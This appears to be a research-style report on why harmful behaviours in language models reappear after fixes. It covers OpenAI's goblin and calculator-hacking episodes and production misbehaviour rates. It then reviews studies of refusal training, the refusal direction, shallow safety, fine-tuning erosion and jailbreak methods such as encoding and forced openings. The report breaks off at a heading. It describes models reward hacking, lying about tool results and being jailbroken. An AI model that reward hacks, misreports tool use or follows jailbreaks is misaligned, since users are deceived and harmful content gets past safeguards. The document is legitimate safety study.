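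Employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. As quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), the instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user’s query". The prompt contained the instruction twice, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back, which suggests that the habit remains in the model's weights.

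So the goblins returned because a new model inherited the cause. The best test of the repair to the rewards and data would be how often goblins appear in the output of a model trained entirely after the repair. OpenAI's account, published on 29 April 2026, six days after the release of GPT-5.5, doesn't include that figure.

A harmful habit would probably be harder to remove than a habit of mentioning goblins. A text search can find every mention of goblins in the model's answers and training data, but no similar search can find all the examples that might teach a model to answer a parent's question about fever syrup from memory.

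### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a less visible behaviour, the model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. Someone who asks what a mortgage will cost might think the model looked up current rates, when it only multiplied two numbers. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

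Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, at what OpenAI says was the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of the GPT-5 releases. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 turns, so the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 must have been higher than that. Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2, which means the rate had fallen by a factor of at least 29. In GPT-5.4 it rose to 35.2, although the forecast was 1.7. That is more than three times the GPT-5.2 rate, but at most about a ninth of the GPT-5.1 rate.

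Whether this was a failed patch depends on what OpenAI did after GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, reports that deception in production traffic, which it defines to include reward hacking, fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6%. A fall that large suggests that something relevant changed, but the card's section on deception doesn't mention a fix for calculator hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and notes that it was present in GPT-5.1, but neither this card nor Williams and colleagues describe a fix.

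Several things could explain these numbers. OpenAI may have changed a reward before GPT-5.2, and later training may have partly undone the effect. OpenAI may instead have added an instruction that someone later removed. Or the fall may have been a by-product of other training, in which case there was no patch.

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations. Even counting only one turn from each, a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases, but the measured rate implies only about 22. A change in what people asked could explain part of the rise. The team estimated that differences between old and new conversations would throw off even its worst forecast by a factor of only about 2.5, and calculator hacking rose by a factor of 3.2. But that estimate came from the same simulation that failed to predict the rise, so it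 can't settle how much of the rise such a change explains.

### Rates across four releases

Goblins and calculator hacking attracted attention because something had gone wrong. Tracking a fixed list of behaviours gives a better picture of how behaviours change in general. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders throughout to measure nine kinds of disallowed content in production over four releases. They report the rates as cases per 100,000 assistant turns.

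| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Other sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
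| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Rates in four categories rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Hate looks most like a case where a fix didn't last, since its rate more than halved and then returned almost exactly to its earlier level. Help with violent crime ended at less than half its starting rate despite a rise in the middle. Help with non-violent crime fell at every step.

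The hate figures record how often that content appeared, but not whether OpenAI had tried to reduce it or how. A category can fall because of a deliberate fix, a side effect of other training, or a change in what users ask for. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI saw a problem in GPT-5.1, patched it for GPT-5.2 and lost the patch in GPT-5.4.

People plausibly used the models differently across the samples, which come from different times of year. The GPT-5 sample runs from 7 August to 11 November 2025, the GPT-5.1 sample covers four weeks in November and December, the GPT-5.2 sample includes Christmas and January, and the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March. School, work, holidays and the news all differed between these periods. Some of the counts are also small. If the extremism figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each rest on a few hundred thousand turns, the fall from 2.0 to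 0.8 would be a handful of cases.

Drift within a single release is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues often found it to be larger than the change between releases. This holds at the median across categories, but in the categories that varied most, the changes between releases were larger. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. OpenAI was also updating system prompts during the study, so some of the variation within a release may reflect patches.

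In the table, harassment fell by a factor of 1.3 and then rose by a factor of 1.1, and ordinary drift could easily explain both changes. Hate changed by a factor of two or more at every release, which is harder to explain by drift.

Deployment simulation can help separate the effect of a new model from changes in how people use it. In one simulation, GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations and produced hate at an estimated rate of 25.1. The rates in real use were 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and, later, 39.0 for GPT-5.4. Taken at face value, the new model accounts for about a third of the rise. The rest would have to come from new kinds of conversation, differences in the product or errors in the simulation.

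The result was much clearer for lying about tools, where a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. The rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 to 206.8 in GPT-5.4, and the estimate from the replay was 198.2. The replay used the old conversations, so nearly all of the increase probably came from GPT-5.4 itself. One release earlier, OpenAI had reported its large fall in deception, a category that includes false statements about tools. But other kinds of deception became rarer in GPT-5.4. False claims to be working in the background fell from 16.0 to 8.3, and needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6.

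The next release, GPT-5.5, is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that some kinds of misalignment were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common, but warns that these estimates are probably biased. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, though OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations led the grader to flag some answers wrongly. In replays of coding work by OpenAI staff, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Almost all the cases were of low severity, such as acting when the user had only asked a question.

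### Test scores that fall and rise

OpenAI also gives fixed sets of prompts to successive models, so changes in how people use the models can't explain differences in the results. It tested its Instant models, the versions of GPT-5 that answer without long reasoning, on a set of known jailbreaks. The October version of GPT-5 Instant gave unsafe answers 15.0% of the time. The rate fell to 2.4% with GPT-5.1 Instant, then rose to 12.2% with GPT-5.2 Instant.

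At least part of the rise was a real return. OpenAI investigated it and attributed some of it to grading errors and the rest to worse behaviour on some requests for illegal activity, which it said it would look into for future updates. Before launching GPT-5.4, the company replaced this test with a harder, multi-turn one. The new test is probably more useful for finding new weaknesses, but we can't tell from its scores whether the old weakness went away.

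Other improvements lasted. In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to make a model disobey its user by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as an email. On a test of these attacks through connected services, GPT-5.1 Thinking failed 21.9% of the time, GPT-5.2 Thinking 2.1% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.2%. On a similar test, with the attacks placed in the results of function calls, the failure rate rose from zero to 0.4% and then 2.2%. OpenAI points out that both tests come from the same data it used for training. The results therefore show that a defence against familiar attacks can last through two later releases, but not how well it works against new attacks.

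A score can also get worse when the behaviour has not returned. On OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, failures in the hate category fell from 19.2% with GPT-5.1 to 5.7% with GPT-5.4, then rose to 13.2% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the poor score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Comparing figures from different system cards is even riskier. The GPT-5.4 card gives GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 16.3% on difficult prompts about non-violent crime. The GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later, gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 1.0%. OpenAI says that it tests the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat, but a gap this large suggests that the prompts, the grading or the model had changed considerably. A reader who compared the older model's figure from one card with the new model's figure from the other could mistake a change in measurement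 for an improvement or a regression.

Test scores can also improve while a problem grows in real use. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, meaning that a model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way. In long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke the behaviour, the share of unsafe replies fell from 14.3% with GPT-5.1 to 4.7% with GPT-5.2 and 1.5% with GPT-5.4. In the simulation reported in the GPT-5.4 system card, the rate also fell, from 16.2 to 9.6 cases per 100,000 turns. After the release, Williams and colleagues found that the real rate had risen from 12.6 to 32.1 cases per 100,000 turns.

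The simulated users may have behaved differently from real ones, more people may have started turning to ChatGPT for company, or a change elsewhere in the product may have contributed. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a developer relying on the tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved just as it became two and a half times as common.

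### Grok and the unauthorised change

A behaviour can also keep appearing because someone changed the system. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Mother Jones, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee. The magazine objected that a chatbot shouldn't be so easy to manipulate if its maker cares about users' safety.

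If xAI's explanation is right, the repeated replies had a single cause, so their number isn't evidence of whether an earlier patch had failed. Reversing the modification would remove that cause completely, which developers can't guarantee when they retrain a model to drop a behaviour. But another employee could still make a similar change, so even a complete repair could be undone unless the company limits who can alter the system and checks their work.

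### Which cases become known

A behaviour that returns is easier to notice than a fix that lasts, so the failure rate among known cases can be far higher than the rate among all patches.

Suppose that developers make 100 patches and that 10 of the behaviours come back. The public hears about 80% of the returns but only 5% of the fixes that last. The known cases will then include 8 returns and, on average, 4.5 lasting fixes. Returns make up 64% of them, although only 10% of the patches failed. In general, if a share r of patches fail, and the public hears about a share a of the failures and a share b of the successes, the share of failures among known cases is

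ra ÷ (ra + (1 − r)b).

Nobody outside the companies knows a or b, so the known cases can't reveal r.

Public cases may also understate how often hidden or embarrassing behaviours return, while exaggerating how often harmless, visible ones do. Anyone can spot a goblin in a model's answer, but a user has little chance of noticing that a model did arithmetic in its browsing tool and presented it as a search. OpenAI found that behaviour by examining large numbers of conversations, and a company without such monitoring might never learn that a similar one had returned. Companies also choose what to publish. A funny story about goblins does OpenAI little harm, while an account of a dangerous behaviour that came back after a fix could bring lawsuits or help attackers.

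The timing of a patch can also make it look as if a behaviour was fixed and then came back. If a behaviour's weekly rate varies between 10 and 40 cases per 100,000 turns because users' questions change, staff are most likely to notice and patch it when the rate is near 40. Even if the patch does nothing, the rate will probably be lower a few weeks later, and at some point it will approach 40 again. The record will then look like a successful fix followed by a return, although the model behaved the same way throughout. Statisticians call the initial fall regression to the mean. A developer can guard against this mistake by running the patched and unpatched models side by side on the same conversations.

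Williams and colleagues chose their 20 categories before they looked at the results for GPT-5.4. This removes some of the bias, because they couldn't pick categories that had got worse. Compared with GPT-5.2, 13 categories became more common and 7 less common, though two of the 13 rose by only about 1%. This is better evidence than anecdotes for the claim that misbehaviour often increases from one model to the next. But it can't give a failure rate for patches, because the list doesn't record which behaviours OpenAI had tried to fix.

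To find out how often fixed behaviours come back, someone would have to start from the fixes and follow each one, including those that nobody complains about afterwards. They could start with one described in the GPT-5.2 system card. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than before, so it added safeguards around the model in ChatGPT, and early tests suggested that they helped. Because it is known when the fix was made, where it was applied and which behaviour it targeted, measuring that behaviour again in ChatGPT would show whether the fix still worked. The production rates from Williams and colleagues don't include this measurement, because they cover only the Thinking models.

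## What does refusal training change inside a model, and what does it leave?

A harmful behaviour can return after a fix if the model is still capable of it. A model's refusals don't show whether refusal training has removed the capability or only stopped the model from using it. Researchers who have looked inside models, mostly small open ones, have usually found that the capability is still there, along with a fairly small change that governs when the model uses it.

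### A small change over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with models simple enough that they knew which skills each one had. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count how often a letter, usually "a", appears in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count only "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared one more time than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

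The fine-tuned model soon did badly when asked for the number of a's, but a simple classifier could still read that number from the model's internal signals. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model better at counting "a" again and worse at counting "b".

Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition a wrapper. If f(x) is the output of the original skill, the fine-tuned model computes

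g(f(x)),

where g can be as slight as adding one. Removing g makes f visible again. If refusal training put a wrapper on the answers about fever syrup, the model would still recall a dose internally, and g would replace it with advice to read the label.

The team also trained the fine-tuned models to count "a" again. They relearned the task within 100 to 1,000 steps if their original training had included plenty of b's, and in about 3,000 if b's had been rare. A comparison model that had originally learned to count "b" rather than "a" needed 4,500 steps, and it succeeded only with a higher learning rate, which makes each step change the weights more.

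A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. The team fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. In one version, an automated classifier then found twists in 12% of the fine-tuned model's stories, the same share as for a model whose training data had never included twists. The team then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may rest on only 16 stories. The models' prediction errors are stronger evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the errors of the models originally trained on twists fell to a level that the comparison models never reached.

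With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change how the counting models processed the strings. So gentle fine-tuning often produces a wrapper, but fine-tuning doesn't always do so. These results may also not apply to refusal training, since counting letters is a very different task from refusing to help with a crime.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied something closer to a safety fix by training GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to write less toxic text. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

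Before the training, the team located weights that push the model towards insults and swear words. Parts of each layer in GPT-2 work by adding up many small contributions:

output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the model's internal state at that point. Each vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that makes certain words more likely, and for some vᵢ those words are toxic. The function σ stays close to zero unless x matches kᵢ, so kᵢ determines which internal states trigger vᵢ.

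Direct preference optimisation (DPO) cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It left the vectors that promote toxic text, and the triggers that activate them, almost unchanged. Tiny changes across the earlier layers had shifted the model's internal activations so that they matched those triggers less often. Strengthening just seven of the triggers raised the score back to 0.458, and the model still wrote as fluently as it had after DPO.

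Jain's team could often trace the change to a few neurons, whereas Lee and colleagues found it spread thinly over many of GPT-2 medium's weights. They suggest that the results differ because DPO penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. The original ability survived in both studies. GPT-2 medium only continues text and doesn't refuse requests, so the GPT-2 result is an analogy for refusal training in a chat model.

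### One direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models that do refuse, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. As a model reads a prompt, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team recorded these states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

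r = (mean state for harmful instructions) − (mean state for harmless instructions).

This difference of means, r, is a direction in the space that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. The team calculated r at many places in each model and kept the version that affected refusals the most and everything else the least.

When the researchers removed the internal state's component along r, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added r to the state, the models refused harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

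This is good evidence that the models had kept their harmful capabilities. Erasing a direction adds no knowledge to a model, so any harmful material it then writes must come from what it had already learned. Erasing the direction also hardly changed other skills. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad set of exam questions with the direction and 79.8% without it. On school mathematics, it scored 91.2% with the direction and 90.8% without it. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell a little in every model, by 2.3 percentage points for Llama-3 70B. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

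The direction didn't account for every refusal. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without the direction gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time with no system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. The Llama-2 result suggests that a written instruction can still produce refusals through some other mechanism.

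Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction represents. It might represent refusal itself, or something like danger that leads the model to refuse. They present their work as proof that such a direction exists in the models they tested, and warn that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

Researchers still use versions of the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also took a difference of means, in two newer models with 8 billion weights each, but it compared prompts that were refused with prompts that were not. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where a model declines because it lacks an ability or because the request is too vague. The directions differed, and those for safety refusals were more similar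 to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused, including when it shouldn't. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core, and each kind also has specific parts that shape how the model words its refusal. Arditi's direction may consist mostly of the shared core.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. A developer who saw only the answer might think the model had failed to recognise the harm, and train it on more examples of harmful requests. The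 fault would actually be in the link between recognising harm and refusing.

Jailbreaks also seem to work in different ways. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal signals, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. On a kind of attack left out of training, their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. They did consistently better only for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

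The probes did not carry over from one kind of jailbreak to the next, which suggests that not all jailbreaks suppress refusal through the same features of the prompt. Arditi's team had found that one attack, which adds a meaningless string to the request, strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but they had tested only one string on a model with 1.8 billion weights. Both findings could be right, because different attacks may act on different features early on and still suppress the same refusal step. A probe for one attack's features would then miss the others, even though erasing a single direction would stop most refusals.

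Kirch and colleagues also showed that some of these features affect behaviour. By using the probes to alter the models' internal states, they could make harmful answers more or less common. Probes that could detect patterns more complex than a straight line worked better, which is further evidence that a single direction does not capture everything relevant.

### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where refusal training takes effect within an answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

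Base models, which have had no refusal training, give far fewer harmful answers when each answer is made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". In one experiment, this opening cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, a similar model from Google. Both models had already learned in pretraining what kind of text usually follows an apology. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe in tests by changing little except how its answers begin.

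To find out whether this had happened in released models, Qi and colleagues had another model write harmful answers to the same requests. They then compared how the safety-trained model and its base model would continue these answers, one token at a time. At position k, the difference between the two is

D(k) = Σ P_safe(w) × log(P_safe(w) ÷ P_base(w)).

The sum runs over every possible next token w. P_safe(w) and P_base(w) are the probabilities the two models assign to w, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge.

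For both Llama and Gemma, the safety-trained model's predictions differed from the base model's far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. When given the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

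Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability that the model continues from there. Suppose that refusal training cuts the probability of a harmful opening from 0.9 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of continuing at 0.8. The model would then give a harmful answer 8 times in 100,000, and most tests would find none. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 55%. This may partly explain why Angell and colleagues got harmful answers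 from safety-trained models when they sampled each request thousands of times.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to train models to recover from a harmful start. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In about half the training examples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The training raised D(k) at later positions and made three kinds of attack less successful.

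| Attack | Successful before | Successful after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Meaningless string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Different settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general usefulness fell only slightly. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the experiment covered only one model, with 7 billion weights. All these attacks also work largely by getting the model past its opening refusal, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

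Later work suggests that training can affect more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models. Overall, the method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, so the gain extended beyond the opening. The method also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the beginning of the answer.

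*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, and much weaker at the words the model was writing. A model with shallow safety training may therefore carry increasingly clear information that its answer is harmful while it keeps writing.

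### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

If refusals depend on a small change, further training can undo it without anyone intending to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered nearly any harmful request. Ten examples can't teach a model about every kind of harm, so it must already have been able to write most of those answers. Harmless, widely used training sets, such as everyday instructions with helpful answers, also weakened refusals in both models, though less.

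In the 2024 study of shallow safety training, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer. Six training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. A second experiment added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. By the end of fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty, compared with 88.9% without it.

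Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on harmless tasks. The table gives the share of harmful answers to the 330 test requests.

| Harmless task | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat with the penalty | Gemma-1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

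Llama became much less safe after being fine-tuned to summarise conversations, while Gemma hardly changed. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but the effect depends on the model and the task. The penalty protected Llama but modestly reduced its performance. For instance, its accuracy on mathematics was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it.

Recent work has found this erosion harder to measure than the early results suggested. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They argue that earlier studies often chose their training settings arbitrarily, although someone adapting a model for real use would choose the version that does the task best. So they tracked accuracy alongside safety. They put 1,840 unsafe questions to the models and used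 Llama Guard, an automated judge, to find harmful answers. These are the harmful shares for the versions with the best accuracy on each task:

| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with written reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
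| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Llama 1B became less safe on every task, but Qwen 4B apparently became much safer on three of the four. Safety usually got worse during the first one or two passes through the training data and then improved. The researchers don't know why it recovered. A study that stopped after one pass could report serious damage that would largely disappear by the time the model was good at its task.

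The two very high figures for multiple-choice science are misleading. The Qwen models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they did so even when asked for help with something dangerous. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so the figures partly reflect a loss of capability rather than a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the answers are coherent before interpreting a safety score.

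The results also depended on which questions were asked and which judge scored the answers. After training on school mathematics, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked only whether the model complied, generally gave higher failure rates than Llama Guard, because a model can respond to an unsafe question without saying anything harmful. For Llama 1B, the failure rates from the two judges often moved in opposite directions.

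The researchers then tried SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during fine-tuning. For Llama 8B on school mathematics, it cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For the same model on science with written reasoning, the most accurate SafeLoRA version reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%.

These experiments resemble a company adapting someone else's model to its own work. A developer's own updates are different because the developer can include safety examples in each new round of training. An update could still weaken an earlier patch, and the developer could detect this with its saved prompts only if they still suited the way the new model answers.

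### How much skill survives a jailbreak

Almost everything known about how refusal works inside a model comes from open models, because outside researchers need the weights to study it. The largest model in Arditi's study had 72 billion weights, and most of the other experiments described here used models with 8 billion or fewer. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying models' internals are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. For leading commercial models, the published evidence on retained capability comes mainly from what they can do when someone gets past their safeguards.

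*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, used harmless questions to measure how much a jailbreak interferes with a model's thinking. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and had them answer multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They assume that the results carry over to harmful questions.

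Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. In that mode a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise a request in code, which made up 19 of the 28. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, so they couldn't answer it. Stronger models could decode it with enough capacity left to reason about it. Most of the other jailbreaks, such as those based on role play, reduced performance by less than 10% for every model above Haiku.

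The jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that mainly need memory. Averaged over all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on graduate-level science questions, where thinking step by step helps most, and by 12.0% on biology questions that models can answer mostly from memory. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just five tests and they also differ in subject and length. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful worked as an agent, and a selection of the jailbreaks cut its performance by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance much more for attackers who want a model to carry out a long task than for those who want an answer to a question.

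Earlier studies had found larger losses. As Zhu and colleagues summarise them, Souly and colleagues (2024) showed that many published jailbreaks produce answers that comply with the request but are poor. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) named this loss the "jailbreak tax" and measured it for eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss exceeded 90% for some attacks in which another model rewrites the request, but was close to zero for fine-tuning and for prompts that contain many examples of compliance.

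The old and new results are consistent if most of the drop in performance comes from the jailbreak itself. Rewriting a request may slightly change its meaning, and encoding it makes it harder for the model to read. Fine-tuning removes the refusals without altering the request, and the model then performs almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on a few examples shouldn't have restored the skills so fully if refusal training had erased them.

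The strongest attack in Anthropic's study also had little effect on the model's performance. It uses an automated search to find text that misleads the safety classifier, and leaves the question itself unchanged. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past the classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. It lowered Opus 4.6's score on the harmless test questions by about 2%, and versions that misled the classifier more effectively didn't lower it further. The researchers advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak will make a model less capable when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

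## Why does a refusal learned for one wording fail for another?

Refusal training usually leaves a model's harmful skills in place, so safety depends on which wordings of a request set off a refusal. Developers can train on only a small sample of the possible wordings. A model that has learned to decline a request will also decline many paraphrases it never saw in training, but some very simple changes to the request get it to answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for these gaps, and researchers still use both.

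### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Some prompts make it impossible to do all three, a conflict that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refer parents to the label instead of giving a dose of fever syrup from memory. A parent asks for the dose and tells the model to reply with only a number. The model can't follow that instruction and also refer the parent to the label. If its training to follow instructions has the stronger effect, it gives a number.

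Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned Morse code from web pages, while every syrup question in its safety training was an ordinary sentence. If someone sends the question in Morse code, the model may be able to read and answer it, but the message looks nothing like the questions it learned to decline.

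Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design jailbreaks and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests taken from the two companies' own safety tests. They also altered some of the attacks to check why those attacks worked. Getting GPT-4 to open its answer with an eager phrase worked for 22% of the requests, but a plain greeting in the same place worked for only 6%. Rules that banned the usual wording of refusals worked for 25%, and the same rules reversed worked for none. The differences are only five and eight requests, though both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

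Rewriting requests in a common computer encoding bypassed refusals for 34% of them on GPT-4 but only 3% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The more capable model was less safe here because it could understand the encoded text, which the older model mostly couldn't read. Wei and colleagues expected that as models improved, they would understand more kinds of input that their safety training didn't cover, unless developers extended that training to match. They also didn't expect larger models to resolve the conflict between competing objectives, because it was built into the training methods of the time, which penalised a model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour.

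The same experiments included an early example of a narrow patch. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded there for 75% of requests but never worked on Claude, which even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But at least one other attack on Claude succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

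Wei's team had no access to either company's training data, so its evidence for the two explanations is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls these explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for the failures are not sufficiently understood.

### Changing only the tense

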